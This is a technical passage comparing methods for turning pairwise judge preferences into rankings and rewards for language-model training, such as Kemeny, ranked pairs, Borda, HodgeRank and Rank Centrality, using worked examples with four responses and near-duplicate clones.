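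According to comments in a graph library for the programming language OCaml, the original procedure breaks ties arbitrarily, and Eades and Lin published a refinement in 1995. The library's version of the refinement picks the tied candidate that lost to the response with the worst record. A lost to C, which has one win and two losses, while B lost to A, which has two wins and one loss. The rule therefore picks A and produces the Slater ranking.

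Greedy removal can also use strengths. If each response is scored by the sum of its log-odds against the others instead of by wins minus losses, C leads with 1.4, ahead of A at −0.2, D at −0.4 and B at −0.8. The procedure places C first and discards its two narrow defeats. A then beats both of the others and B beats D, so the order is C, A, B, D, the same as the Kemeny ranking. C therefore comes last in the run that starts with A because that run leaves out strengths, not because of the greedy shortcut. The OCaml library adds up weights, whereas Servo's *greedy_feedback_arc_set* documentation describes a function that ignores them, so a developer who collects strengths and passes them to that function gets the same result as from verdicts alone.

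### Ranked pairs

Another greedy method, ranked pairs, starts from the contests instead of the responses. It goes through them from the most to the least decisive and accepts each result unless it would complete a loop with results it has already accepted. For the four responses, it proceeds as follows:

1. C beats A with 92%. Accept.
2. A beats B with 82%. Accept.
3. A beats D with 69%. Accept.
4. D beats C with 65%. Reject, because C beats A and A beats D.
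5. B beats C with 62%. Reject, because C beats A and A beats B.
6. B beats D with 55%. Accept.

The accepted results give the order C, A, B, D, which again matches the Kemeny ranking. The method never discards a decisive result to keep several narrow ones, because it accepts the decisive result before it considers the narrow ones.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares Kemeny ranking with ranked pairs, the greedy method, as ways of ranking AI systems. Both put a Condorcet winner first if one exists. The computation for ranked pairs grows with the cube of the number of candidates, while computing a Kemeny ranking by listing every order grows factorially. Only ranked pairs is guaranteed to withstand the addition of near-duplicate candidates.

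Ranked pairs makes little sense when only the winner of each pair is recorded, because all contests are then equally decisive and the tie-break alone determines the order in which the method considers them. If the program takes the example's pairs in alphabetical order, from A and B to C and D, it returns C, A, B, D. In the reverse order, it returns A, B, D, C.

### What happens to an upset win over the favourite

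When the data record only which response won each comparison, deleting as few edges as possible tends to erase wins by weak responses over the favourite. Suppose a weak response, C, beats the favourite, A. Every response that loses to A and beats C then forms a three-way cycle with C's win. The better A's record and the worse C's, the more of these cycles there are, and deleting C's win over A breaks them all.

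Suppose a group has eight responses. A beats six middling responses, all six beat C, and C beats A. An order that keeps C's win has to override at least six other verdicts, one for each middling response, while an order that drops C's win can override only that one. The Slater ranking therefore puts A first and C last, no matter how clear C's win was.

If the judge slips at random, this is often the right correction, for the reasons given in the previous section.

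But an upset can also be the most informative verdict in the group. Suppose A is a polished Lisbon itinerary that schedules a museum for the day it is closed, and C is a thin answer that mentions the closing day. A judge that sees the two side by side may notice A's mistake, but it has no reason to check when it compares A with the other six responses. Minimum removal then deletes the only verdict that reflects the mistake, so the flawed itinerary ranks first and training reinforces it.

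Taking the strength of each preference into account may or may not preserve such a verdict. Suppose the judge votes five times on each pair. C beats A 5–0, each of the six middling responses beats C 3–2, and all other contests end 5–0 and are consistent with one another. Overriding C's win over A goes against a margin of five votes, while overriding the six narrow results goes against six margins of one vote each, or six votes in total.

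| What the method counts | Cost of overriding C's win over A | Cost of overriding C's six losses | Place of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 1 | 6 | last |
| Vote margins | 5 | 6 | last |
| Log-odds | 2.40 | 2.02 | first |

The log-odds in the last row use Liu, Chen and Yan's formula, which adds half a vote to each side so that a unanimous result stays finite. A 5–0 result then has log-odds of ln(5.5/0.5) = 2.40, and a 3–2 result has log-odds of ln(3.5/2.5) = 0.34. Ranked pairs also puts C first, because it accepts all the unanimous results before it processes the narrow ones.

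Choosing "Kemeny ranking with strengths" therefore doesn't settle where C is ranked, because that also depends on how strength is measured. Vote margins, which the standard Kemeny formula uses, let many narrow results outweigh a unanimous one. Log-odds give near-unanimous results extra weight. This works well if the judge's unanimous results are reliable, but is risky if the judge repeats the same mistake five times.

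### Equally good orders and approximate ones

Several orders sometimes tie for best under Kemeny's rule. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with the same strength, the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each contradict one verdict, the fewest possible. Every response comes first in one of these orders and last in another. The same three-way tie occurs in the 16 four-response tournaments that contain a loop of three and one response outside any loop. The software then has to choose one of the three orders, so even an exact solver needs an arbitrary rule for ties, as greedy methods do.

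George and Dimitrakakis prove that two tables of vote shares can differ by an arbitrarily small amount and still have exactly opposite Kemeny rankings. This can happen when every contest is nearly tied, because a few votes can then reverse every majority and move a response from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The amount of disagreement that the ranking leaves is more stable. They also prove that if the shares in two tables differ by ε in total, the Kemeny ranking from one table leaves at most ε more disagreement with the other table than that table's own Kemeny ranking does.

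Approximation guarantees have the same limitation. *Aggregating Inconsistent Information* (Ailon, Charikar and Newman, 2008) analyses a method that picks a random response as a pivot, puts the responses that beat it in front and those that lose to it behind, and then repeats this within each part. On the bare verdicts of the example, starting with B or D gives the Slater ranking. Starting with A gives C, A, B, D, and starting with C gives B, D, C, A, each of which contradicts two verdicts. On average the method contradicts 1.5 verdicts, compared with a minimum of 1.

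They prove that in any tournament the average number of overridden verdicts is at most three times the minimum. The method overrides a verdict between two responses only when the pivot forms a loop of three with them. The factor of three arises because each member of such a loop is equally likely to become the pivot, so the method overrides one of the three verdicts at random, while every possible order must override at least one of them.

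Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's method for tournaments can get as close to the minimum as the user likes, but Fogel, d'Aspremont and Vojnovic (2014), in *Spectral Ranking Using Seriation*, consider it rather demanding to compute in practice. The Eades–Lin–Smyth procedure is guaranteed to discard somewhat under half of all arrows. Staying within half is easy, because for any order, at least one of that order and its reverse discards no more than half.

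These guarantees all limit the number of contradicted verdicts, but not how far a response can be from its place in the best order. In the example, seven orders contradict at most two verdicts, which is within a factor of two of the minimum. A comes first in three of them, B in three and C in one. A method that guarantees this factor could return any of the seven, including B, D, C, A, which puts the winner of the Slater ranking last.

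## What do win counting and spectral ranking reward?

Kemeny ranking and greedy edge removal rank responses by overruling particular verdicts. Win counting and spectral ranking instead score each response using all of its contests, so nobody has to choose which verdicts to overrule. Win counting adds up a response's results regardless of its opponents, while spectral ranking gives more credit for beating a response that itself scores well.

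### Counting wins and counting votes

The Copeland score counts the contests a response wins, counting a tie as half a win, and the Borda score averages the response's vote shares. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) presents the two as the same calculation with different inputs, since Copeland first rounds each vote share to a win or a loss. Here are both scores for the four responses from the earlier sections.

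| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Contests won | Sum of shares | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 82% | 8% | 69% | 2 | 1.59 | 53% |
| B | 18% | – | 62% | 55% | 2 | 1.35 | 45% |
| C | 92% | 38% | – | 35% | 1 | 1.65 | 55% |
| D | 31% | 45% | 65% | – | 1 | 1.41 | 47% |

Copeland ties A and B for first place and C and D for last. Borda ranks them C, A, D, B. B drops to last because it wins two contests narrowly and loses the third badly, while C rises to first because it wins one contest by a wide margin and loses the other two narrowly.

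*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) defines the Copeland score as wins minus losses, which gives the same order as counting wins. Under either definition, a tournament with a cycle always produces a tie. If n responses all had different numbers of wins, those numbers would have to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. The response with n − 1 wins would beat all the others, the response with n − 2 would beat all but that one, and so on, so there would be no cycle. Copeland therefore always gives some responses in a cyclic group equal rewards.

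A minimal change to a vote share near 50% can also reorder the responses under Copeland scoring, as Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. Suppose B's share against D slips from 55% to 49%. D then has two wins and B has one, so D joins A at the top and B drops to the bottom with C. The Borda order stays the same, because B's total falls by only 0.06 and D's rises by the same amount.

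The Borda result is also close. C leads A by just 0.06 in the sum of shares, so a developer would need several hundred votes per pair to have a 95% chance of seeing C ahead.

### Least squares leads back to counting

HodgeRank looks like a different kind of method. It chooses scores whose differences fit the observed comparisons best in the least-squares sense. For bare verdicts, let Y(i, j) be 1 if response i beat response j and −1 if it lost. HodgeRank then minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

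(s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))²

where s(i) is the score of response i. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every i

sum over the other responses j of (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j)) = 0

Adding a constant to every score changes none of the differences, so we can make the scores add up to zero. The terms s(i) − s(j) then sum to n × s(i), and the terms Y(i, j) sum to the wins of i minus its losses. Therefore

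s(i) = (wins − losses) / n

In a group without ties, wins minus losses equals 2 × wins − (n − 1), so HodgeRank puts the responses in the same order as Copeland does. In the example, A and B each get 0.25, and C and D each get −0.25.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows that when every pair of responses has been compared, a response's HodgeRank score is the average of its results, whatever scale those results are on. HodgeRank gives the Borda order when the inputs are vote margins, and scores of C 0.35, A −0.05, D −0.10 and B −0.20 when they are log-odds. It is more useful when some comparisons are missing, because simple totals then depend on which opponents a response was compared with.

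When a result is unanimous, its log-odds are infinite. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* defines such entries as zero and leaves the pair out of the fit. A 5–0 win would then count for nothing, even though a 4–1 win would count for a lot. The half-vote correction from the previous section avoids this.

HodgeRank also measures how much of the data its scores fail to explain. The six verdicts in the example have a total squared size of 6, and the fitted scores account for 1, leaving 83% unexplained. Four responses with a consistent ranking would still leave 17% unexplained, because bare verdicts treat a win over a neighbour in the ranking as equal to a win over the worst response. With log-odds instead of bare verdicts, the scores in the example leave 93% unexplained. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* argues that when the cyclic part of the data is this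 large, there is no reason to consider the scores more informative than the cycles. A pipeline could record the unexplained percentage for every prompt with almost no extra computation.

### Why a reward model ranks by Borda score

Recall that a Bradley–Terry reward model with a free score for each response ranks by Borda score. The reason is a short calculation. Write p(y, z) for the share of votes that response y wins against response z. The model predicts this share as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the fitted score. If the judge compares all pairs equally often, the fit is best when, for every response y,

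sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of p(y, z)

The model therefore matches each response's total share of votes, though not necessarily its share in any single contest. If each sum also includes a contest of the response with itself, worth one half, the left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher total on the right always has a higher score.

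In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this for unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. They add a small penalty on large scores so that the fit has exactly one solution. Their theorem holds even if the votes do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. It covers what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which criterion they used. Cycles from conflicting criteria are one result of hidden context.

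In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.15 for C, 0.09 for A, −0.09 for D and −0.15 for B. The model predicts that C beats A 52% of the time, although C won 92% of the votes between them. It also predicts that C beats B 57% of the time and D 56% of the time, although C won only 38% and 35% of those votes. C's predicted total still matches its actual total because these two overestimates offset the underestimate against A.

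The result depends on comparing all pairs equally often. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score more generally as the chance of being preferred to a randomly drawn opponent, so a response that is drawn more often has more influence on the scores. Leaving out a single pair can change the outcome. If the judge never compares A with C, the remaining five contests give the order A, D, B, C, which moves C from first to last.

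Reducing the votes to majority labels changes the right side of the equation. Each p(y, z) becomes 1 or 0, so the total becomes the number of contests won, and the same fitting procedure ranks by Copeland score. In the example, A and B now get equal scores, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above those of C and D. C drops from first to joint last, although the loss function and the reward model's design are unchanged. (If the labels contain no cycle, the fit has no finite solution without the penalty, because stretching the scores further apart always lowers the loss.)

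### How reliable is counting?

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the strongest result in favour of counting. They call their method Copeland, but it counts every individual vote a response wins rather than every majority, so with many votes it produces the Borda order. They ask when counting finds the k items with the highest average shares. With n items and an average of m comparisons per pair, it succeeds almost surely if the gap in average share between item k and item k + 1 is at least

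8 × √(ln n / (n × m))

They also prove that no method can guarantee an error rate below one in seven when the gap may be as small as one seventh of that square root. Counting is therefore the best possible method up to a constant factor. The theorem holds for any set of vote shares, including cyclic ones.

The constant is too large for the guarantee to apply to groups of the size used in training. With 16 responses and one verdict per pair, the formula requires a gap of 3.3, but no gap can exceed 1. The negative result still applies, so every method risks choosing the wrong top group when the gap may be as small as 0.06.

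They also compared counting with Spectral MLE, a method designed for data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, on simulated sets of 500 items. Both methods found the top 125 without error when the data followed that model. They then changed one item so that it beat the best quarter of the others and lost to the rest, much as C beats A and loses to B and D. Counting still made no errors, but Spectral MLE no longer found the right items.

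In these simulations, the right answer is defined as the items with the highest average share, which is the quantity counting estimates. The results show that counting reliably recovers the Borda order, but not whether a developer should want that order. Another test used crowdsourced comparisons whose correct answers were known independently. Workers judged distances between cities, the pitch of piano keys and the number of spelling mistakes in texts, and got 17%, 20% and 40% of the comparisons wrong, respectively. Counting was consistently better than Spectral MLE at finding the true top items.

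By contrast, Fogel and colleagues prove that their method, SerialRank, can recover a true order from a nearly complete set of comparisons with some errors, and that it tolerates more such errors than simple scoring does. The proof assumes that a true order exists and that the errors have no strong pattern. SerialRank measures how similar two items are by how often they have the same result against the same opponents, then arranges the items in a chain with similar ones close together. On the bare verdicts of the example, it gives the order A, B, D, C, which is the Slater ranking. It is spectral in the broad sense that it uses an eigenvector, but it involves no random walk and gives no extra credit for beating a strong opponent.

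### Rank Centrality: a walk from losers to winners

Spectral ranking, as used here, scores responses using a random walk over them. At each step, the walk tends to move from the current response to one that beat it, so over time it spends more time at responses that are hard to beat. A response's score is the long-run fraction of time the walk spends there.

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, define the best-known version. The probability of moving from response i to response j is

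P(i, j) = (share of votes that j wins against i) / d

where d is the largest number of opponents that any response has, here 3. With the remaining probability, the walk stays where it is. On the bare verdicts of the example, the transition matrix is:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

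A has one loss, to C, so the walk leaves A only for C and otherwise stays. The scores are the stationary distribution, meaning the probabilities that another step of the walk leaves unchanged. For each response, the probability flowing out must equal the probability flowing in, so

score × number of losses = sum of the scores of the responses it beat

If each letter stands for that response's score, this gives A = B + D, B = C + D, 2C = A and 2D = C. The solution that adds up to 1 is A = 0.4, B = 0.3, C = 0.2 and D = 0.1.

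Copeland ties C with D, and D beat C. Rank Centrality still puts C ahead because C's one win was against A, which has a score of 0.4, while D's one win was against C, which has a score of 0.2.

To account for the strength of preferences, these equations can use vote shares instead of wins and losses. The scores then become C 0.30, A 0.26, D 0.23 and B 0.22, the same order as Borda.

In the random-walk formula that Busa-Fekete and colleagues print, the walk moves from each option towards those it beats, so a program that implements the formula as written gives high scores to options that lose.

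When the judge gives only bare verdicts, the method can fail to separate weaker responses from one another. If one response beats all the others, the walk eventually reaches it and can never leave. That response scores 1 and the rest score 0, however they did against one another. In general, all the probability ends up in the top group, the smallest set whose members each beat every response outside it. Responses outside that set receive equal rewards even when the verdicts rank them clearly.

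Negahban and colleagues offer a regularised version that adds a small number of imaginary votes to each side. With one imaginary vote per side, a single win counts as a two-thirds share, so the walk can always leave. The scores in the example become A 0.30, B 0.28, C 0.22 and D 0.20. The order is unchanged, but A and B are now close together, as are C and D, so the scores nearly match the Copeland result.

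### Changing the normalisation

A natural alternative to dividing by the same number d for every response is to divide each row of the matrix by its own total, which makes the walk move at every step. From A, which lost only to C, the walk then always goes to C. From D, which lost to A and B, it goes to each of them half the time.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) compares this walk to a fan who keeps switching to a team that has just beaten their current favourite. The walk is PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, without the random jumps between pages.

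When every pair has the same number of votes, the row-normalised score is proportional to the Rank Centrality score multiplied by the number of losses. If the data include strengths, the multiplier is the total share of votes lost. With bare verdicts, A and C tie for first with 4/13 each (about 0.31), followed by B with 0.23 and D with 0.15. Multiplying by losses raises C to A's level because C has lost twice as often. With strengths, the order is C, D, A, B.

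The effect is larger in the group of eight from the previous section, where A beats six middling responses, all six beat C, and C beats A. Suppose the six have a consistent order among themselves.

| Method, on bare verdicts | Place of C among eight |
|---|---|
| Copeland | tied for last |
| Rank Centrality | fourth |
| Row-normalised walk | tied for first |

C wins only one of its seven contests, but it ranks first under row normalisation because every visit to A leads straight to C. Any response that is the only one to beat the favourite will score at least as high as the favourite, even if it loses every other contest.

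Row normalisation also favours responses that appear in more comparisons. In an example from *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, the weakest of three teams ranks first once it plays six times as many matches against each of the others, even though its win rate stays the same. Dividing by losses, as Rank Centrality in effect does, restores the correct order.

The Bradley–Terry model justifies Rank Centrality's normalisation but not the row-normalised walk's. In this model, each response has a positive strength w, and j beats i with probability w(j) / (w(i) + w(j)). If the walk is at each response with probability proportional to its strength, the flow from i to j is proportional to w(i) × w(j) / (w(i) + w(j)). The flow from j to i is the same, so the two cancel and the stationary distribution is proportional to the strengths. With enough votes, Rank Centrality therefore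 recovers the true strengths.

Negahban and colleagues tested this on simulated Bradley–Terry data with 400 items, where the judge compared only some of the pairs. Rank Centrality was about as accurate as fitting the Bradley–Terry model directly. The errors of the row-normalised walk and Borda counting did not fall to zero, however many votes each pair received. Borda counting did poorly in this test because pairs were missing, so a response compared with weak opponents looked better than it was. This cannot happen when every pair of responses in a group is compared.

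### Should a win over a strong response count for more?

Spectral ranking rests on an intuition that *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010) states as an objection to averaging: a preference over a highly rated option should convey more than the same preference over a poorly rated one. A response should get more credit for beating the favourite because the favourite is harder to beat.

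Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, this argument fails when every response is compared with every other. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* explains that the number of wins is then a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information the results provide about the strengths. Beating the favourite is harder, but a response that does so and finishes with the same number of wins as another must also have lost to a weaker opponent, and the two results offset each other. The same article cites Rubinstein's 1980 axiomatic argument for ranking complete round-robins by wins.

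Rank Centrality's guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer it to win counting on cyclic data from a complete tournament. The guarantee requires the Bradley–Terry model to be true, and if the model is true, the number of wins is enough to rank the items. If C has something that A lacks, so that the model is false, C's win over A may deserve special weight, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Rank Centrality also treats wins and losses differently. For complete comparisons, it has the same equations as an older method called fair bets. In fair bets, each loser pays the winner an amount that depends only on the loser, and the amounts are set so that everybody breaks even. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* notes that fair bets violates inversion, the condition that reversing every preference should reverse the ranking.

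Suppose the prompt in the example asks the judge which response is worse instead of which is better, and the judge gives the same verdicts with the roles exchanged. Rank Centrality then scores how bad the responses are: C 0.4, D 0.3, A 0.2 and B 0.1. From best to worst, the order is B, A, D, C, whereas the original question produced A, B, C, D. Copeland and Borda give the same order for both questions.

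*On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) discusses a symmetric version, Copeland fair bets, which adds the ratings from the two directions. On the bare verdicts of the example, the asymmetries cancel, leaving the Copeland order, in which A ties with B, and C ties with D.

### Strength moves C further than most changes of method

The table lists the orders for the four responses, with the Kemeny results from the previous section for comparison. An equals sign marks a tie.

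| Method | From bare verdicts | With strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A, B, D, C | C, A, B, D |
| Counting (Copeland, Borda) | A = B, C = D | C, A, D, B |
| HodgeRank (verdicts, log-odds) | A = B, C = D | C, A, D, B |
| Rank Centrality | A, B, C, D | C, A, D, B |
| Row-normalised walk | A = C, B, D | C, D, A, B |

Every method ranks C first when given the strength of each preference. Given only the winner of each pair, Kemeny, counting, HodgeRank and Rank Centrality all rank C in the bottom half, while the row-normalised walk ties C for first because C beat A. For a developer choosing among the first four, asking the judge for several votes per pair, or keeping the votes already collected, changes C's rank more than switching algorithms does.

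This is one example, and its most lopsided contest happens to be an upset. If C had beaten A by 51% to 49%, adding strengths would have helped C very little.

Two methods can also produce the same order and still train the model differently, because the optimiser uses the scores, including the gaps between them. Here are the group-relative advantages for three methods that all give the order C, A, D, B.

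| Method, with strengths | C | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | +1.2 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Rank Centrality | +1.5 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| HodgeRank on log-odds | +1.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

A ranks second under all three methods, but training clearly reinforces it under Borda, barely reinforces it under Rank Centrality, and makes it less likely under HodgeRank. HodgeRank uses the log-odds scale, where C's win over A is so large that it pulls A's score below the group's mean.

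Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how close the scores were. The four Borda scores lie between 45% and 55%, yet the advantages are about as large as they would be if the responses differed greatly in quality.

### How far apart can two methods be?

Tran (2011) proves in *Pairwise ranking* that different methods can produce arbitrarily different orders from the same comparisons. For any two of the three methods in the theorem, and any two orders of the same four or more items, even exact opposites, there is a table of comparisons for which one method returns the first order and the other returns the second.

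The three methods are HodgeRank, the principal eigenvector and the tropical eigenvector. The principal eigenvector method, which Saaty developed for business decisions, starts with a table of ratios showing how many times better one item is than another, and takes the scores from the table's leading eigenvector. The tropical eigenvector method replaces the sums in that calculation with maxima, so its scores depend heavily on the most inconsistent cycle in the data. The theorem does not cover Kemeny ranking, Copeland or Rank Centrality, and it applies to tables that record how strongly one item is preferred to another, not just which one wins.

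With three items, all three methods give identical scores. With four, they can differ even on unremarkable data. In one of Tran's examples, no ratio is more extreme than about 1.6 to 1 (roughly a 61% to 39% vote), and the table passes a standard consistency check. HodgeRank and the principal eigenvector rank item 4 second, but the tropical eigenvector ranks it last. For the log-odds of responses A to D, all three methods rank C first, but the tropical eigenvector ranks D second and ties A with B.

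The theorem establishes that such tables exist, but not how often a judge would produce one, and it does not extend to every pair of methods. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* cites a theorem by Saari and Merlin that, for the same votes, Borda always ranks the Kemeny winner above the Kemeny loser, and Kemeny always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser. The two methods can therefore never give exactly opposite orders, but they can disagree in any way that satisfies these constraints.

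## Which kinds of response does each method favour?

Knowing which kinds of response each method tends to reward helps a developer choose between them. The methods treat some kinds similarly and others very differently.

### The response that everyone can accept

Suppose a third of the judges most want museums in their Lisbon itinerary, a third want food and a third want beaches. The group contains one itinerary for each interest and one that mixes all three. Each judge ranks the itinerary for their own interest first and the mixed one second.

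The mixed itinerary beats each of the others with two thirds of the votes, because only one third of the judges prefer any particular specialised itinerary to it. It is therefore a Condorcet winner, and every method in the previous two sections ranks it first. No judge ranks it first, so a poll that counted only first choices would give it no votes. Pairwise comparison therefore helps a broadly acceptable response, and the choice of method matters only once one group of judges is large enough to outvote the others.

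### The response that a narrow majority prefers

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Votes against red | Votes against blue | Votes against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
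| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Borda picks red, although three of the five people put blue first. Blue wins both of its contests 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner, and Kemeny ranking, ranked pairs and Copeland all pick it. Rank Centrality gives blue the whole score when its input is only the majority verdicts, but puts red first, with 0.46 to blue's 0.43, when its input is the vote shares. HodgeRank also switches from blue to red when its input is log-odds instead of verdicts.

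Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red the wrong answer and point out that it wins only because green is an option. Without green, blue beats red 3–2 under any method. Nobody changed their mind about red and blue, so green's presence alone reversed their order. Borda therefore violates a condition that voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Green is not quite irrelevant, though. The votes on it reveal that two people put blue below even green, which is some evidence of how much they dislike it, and Borda uses that evidence. What is harder to defend is that the result depends on how many green-like responses the group happens to contain. If a share p of the judges has the blue-first ranking, the rest have the red-first ranking, and the group contains g responses like green, Borda ranks red above blue whenever

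p < (g + 1) / (g + 2)

Under Borda, red stays ahead until blue's majority reaches two thirds if there is one green, and about 94% in a group of 16 with 14 greens. The more poor responses the group contains, the more Borda favours the compromise, and their number depends on the model's sampling.

Nehring (2018) criticises Borda for being sensitive to options that everybody ranks below some other option, such as green, which everybody here ranks below red. One of his remedies weights each opponent by how often people rank it first. Nobody ranks green first, so beating it would add nothing to an option's score.

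The majority methods need enough votes on each pair to identify the majority. Suppose a pipeline asks one randomly chosen person about each pair of colours and counts wins. Red comes first with probability 40% and blue with probability 36%, and in the remaining 24% of cases the three verdicts form a loop in which blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue. A response's expected number of wins equals the sum of its vote shares across its pairs, so counting wins from single verdicts favours the same responses as Borda on average, even though it has the form of Copeland's method.

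The methods also differ in how much training reinforces the runner-up. Borda gives red a group-relative advantage of +0.9 and blue +0.5, so training makes both more likely. Copeland gives blue +1.2 and red zero, so red gets no direct reinforcement.

### The response that beats the favourite

Response C from the earlier sections, which beats A easily and loses narrowly to B and D, comes last in the Slater ranking and first in the Kemeny ranking. The vote shares in that example cannot come from voters with fixed rankings, but *Kemeny's rule and Slater's rule* (Klamler, 2003) shows that even with ordinary ranked ballots, the option one rule ranks first can be the one the other ranks last.

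Aazami and Bray (2025), in *p-orderings*, place the two rules on a single scale. They define a contest's margin as the winner's votes minus the loser's, and choose the order that minimises

sum of margin^p over all contests that the order contradicts

As p approaches 0, the penalty for contradicting any contest approaches 1, which gives the Slater ranking. At p = 1, the penalty equals the margin, which gives the Kemeny ranking. If no two margins are equal, then for large enough p the largest margin outweighs all the smaller ones together, which gives the ranked pairs ranking.

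Among the four responses, C beats A by 84 percentage points but loses to B by 24 and to D by 30. Ranking C last overrides its win over A, for a penalty of 84^p. Ranking C first overrides its losses to B and D, for a penalty of 24^p + 30^p. The penalties are equal at p ≈ 0.61, so C is ranked last below that value and first above it.

In the earlier group of eight, C beat the favourite 5–0 and lost to each of six middling responses 3–2. The penalty is 5^p for ranking C below the favourite and 6 for ranking it first. C moves to the top only when p exceeds 1.11, so squaring the margins would put it first.

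Aazami and Bray prove that powers of the margin are the only continuous cost functions that depend only on the size of the margin, never fall as it grows, and give the same ranking when every margin is multiplied by the same number. A developer who accepts those conditions still has to choose the exponent p, and in both examples p determines whether training reinforces or suppresses an upset winner. The log-odds cost in *Close and Sort* is not a power of the margin because it rises ever more steeply as a contest approaches unanimity.

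### Responses with near-duplicates

In voting theory, options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study clones in a looser sense, such as two answers that differ by one synonym. They construct a population of three annotator types in which *a* beats *b* with 64% of the votes, *b* beats *c* with 64%, and *c* beats *a* with 55%. If each response also gets half a vote against itself, the Borda totals are 1.59 for *a*, 1.50 for *b* and 1.41 for *c*.

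Adding an exact copy of c, the weakest of the three, raises b's total by another 0.64 and a's by only 0.45. The totals become 2.14 for b, 2.04 for a and 1.91 for each copy of c, so b overtakes a, even though b has not improved and a still beats b.

The same votes give these results under the other methods. Copies of c count as one entry.

| Method | One c | Two copies of c | Three copies of c |
|---|---|---|---|
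| Borda | a, b, c | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| Copeland | all tied | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| Slater | all tied | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| Kemeny, with strengths | a, b, c | a, b, c | b, c, a |
| Rank Centrality, with strengths | a, b, c | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| Ranked pairs | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c |

The Copeland ranking changes because each copy of c gives b one more win and a one more loss. The Slater ranking changes because each copy creates another loop through a's win over b. With one c, overriding any one of the three verdicts breaks the loop. With two, overriding a's win over b breaks both loops, so the method drops that verdict and puts a last.

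Kemeny ranking takes slightly more copies of c to change its order. Three are enough, because a's win over b has 2.82 times the margin of c's win over a. If the penalty for reversing a win were its margin raised to the power p, more than 2.82^p copies would be needed, which is eight when p is 2. Ranked pairs accepts a's win over b before c's narrower win over a, so no number of copies changes its order.

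That protection depends on knowing the strength of each win. If the pipeline records only who won each contest and processes the contests in random order, ranked pairs has a 33% chance of rejecting a's win over b when there is one copy of c, and a 47% chance when there are two. The protection also depends on the judge treating the copies alike. A noisy judge may decide that b beats one copy and loses to the other, in which case the copies are no longer clones in the formal sense.

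Under Copeland, each added copy of a weak response gives one more win to every response that beats it, so copies cannot change the order of two responses that both beat it. A response loses ground only if it lost to the copied one, as a did to c. Under Borda, copies can change the gap between two responses even when both beat the copied one. In the colour example, which has no loop, red gains more than blue from each additional green because it beats green by more.

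Duplicates can also distort the gap between two ratings without changing their order. Lanctot and colleagues describe three players in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. When the players include ten copies of B, Elo ratings, a form of the Bradley–Terry model, predict that A beats C only 63% of the time.

### Why sampled groups contain near-duplicates

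If the model takes the same approach to a prompt half the time, a group of 16 responses will contain, on average, eight that use it. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely, which tends to make later groups more alike.

When every response in a group comes from the current model, a response's Borda score estimates how often it would beat a fresh answer from that model. Common answers count for more because the model gives them more often. A developer may want this, so copies are not necessarily a fault in the data. A method that resists clones instead gives each distinct idea about the same influence, however rarely the model produces it. The drawback of Borda scoring is that a response's score changes as the model does. If training shifts the model from c towards b, the group will contain more copies of b, which raises the score of a, because a beats b.

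Duplicate responses also affect reward models. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method, which fits a Bradley–Terry model with a penalty on large scores, is not robust to clones. If a method is robust, adding a response changes each score by less than any chosen amount, provided the response is similar enough to an existing one.

Their alternative weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, three points in a square at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last point at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and its original together get the remaining 0.42. The weighted fit orders responses by their weighted win rate, and they prove that it is robust to clones if annotators value similar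 responses similarly. In the case of a, b and c above, giving each copy of c half the weight puts a back in first place.

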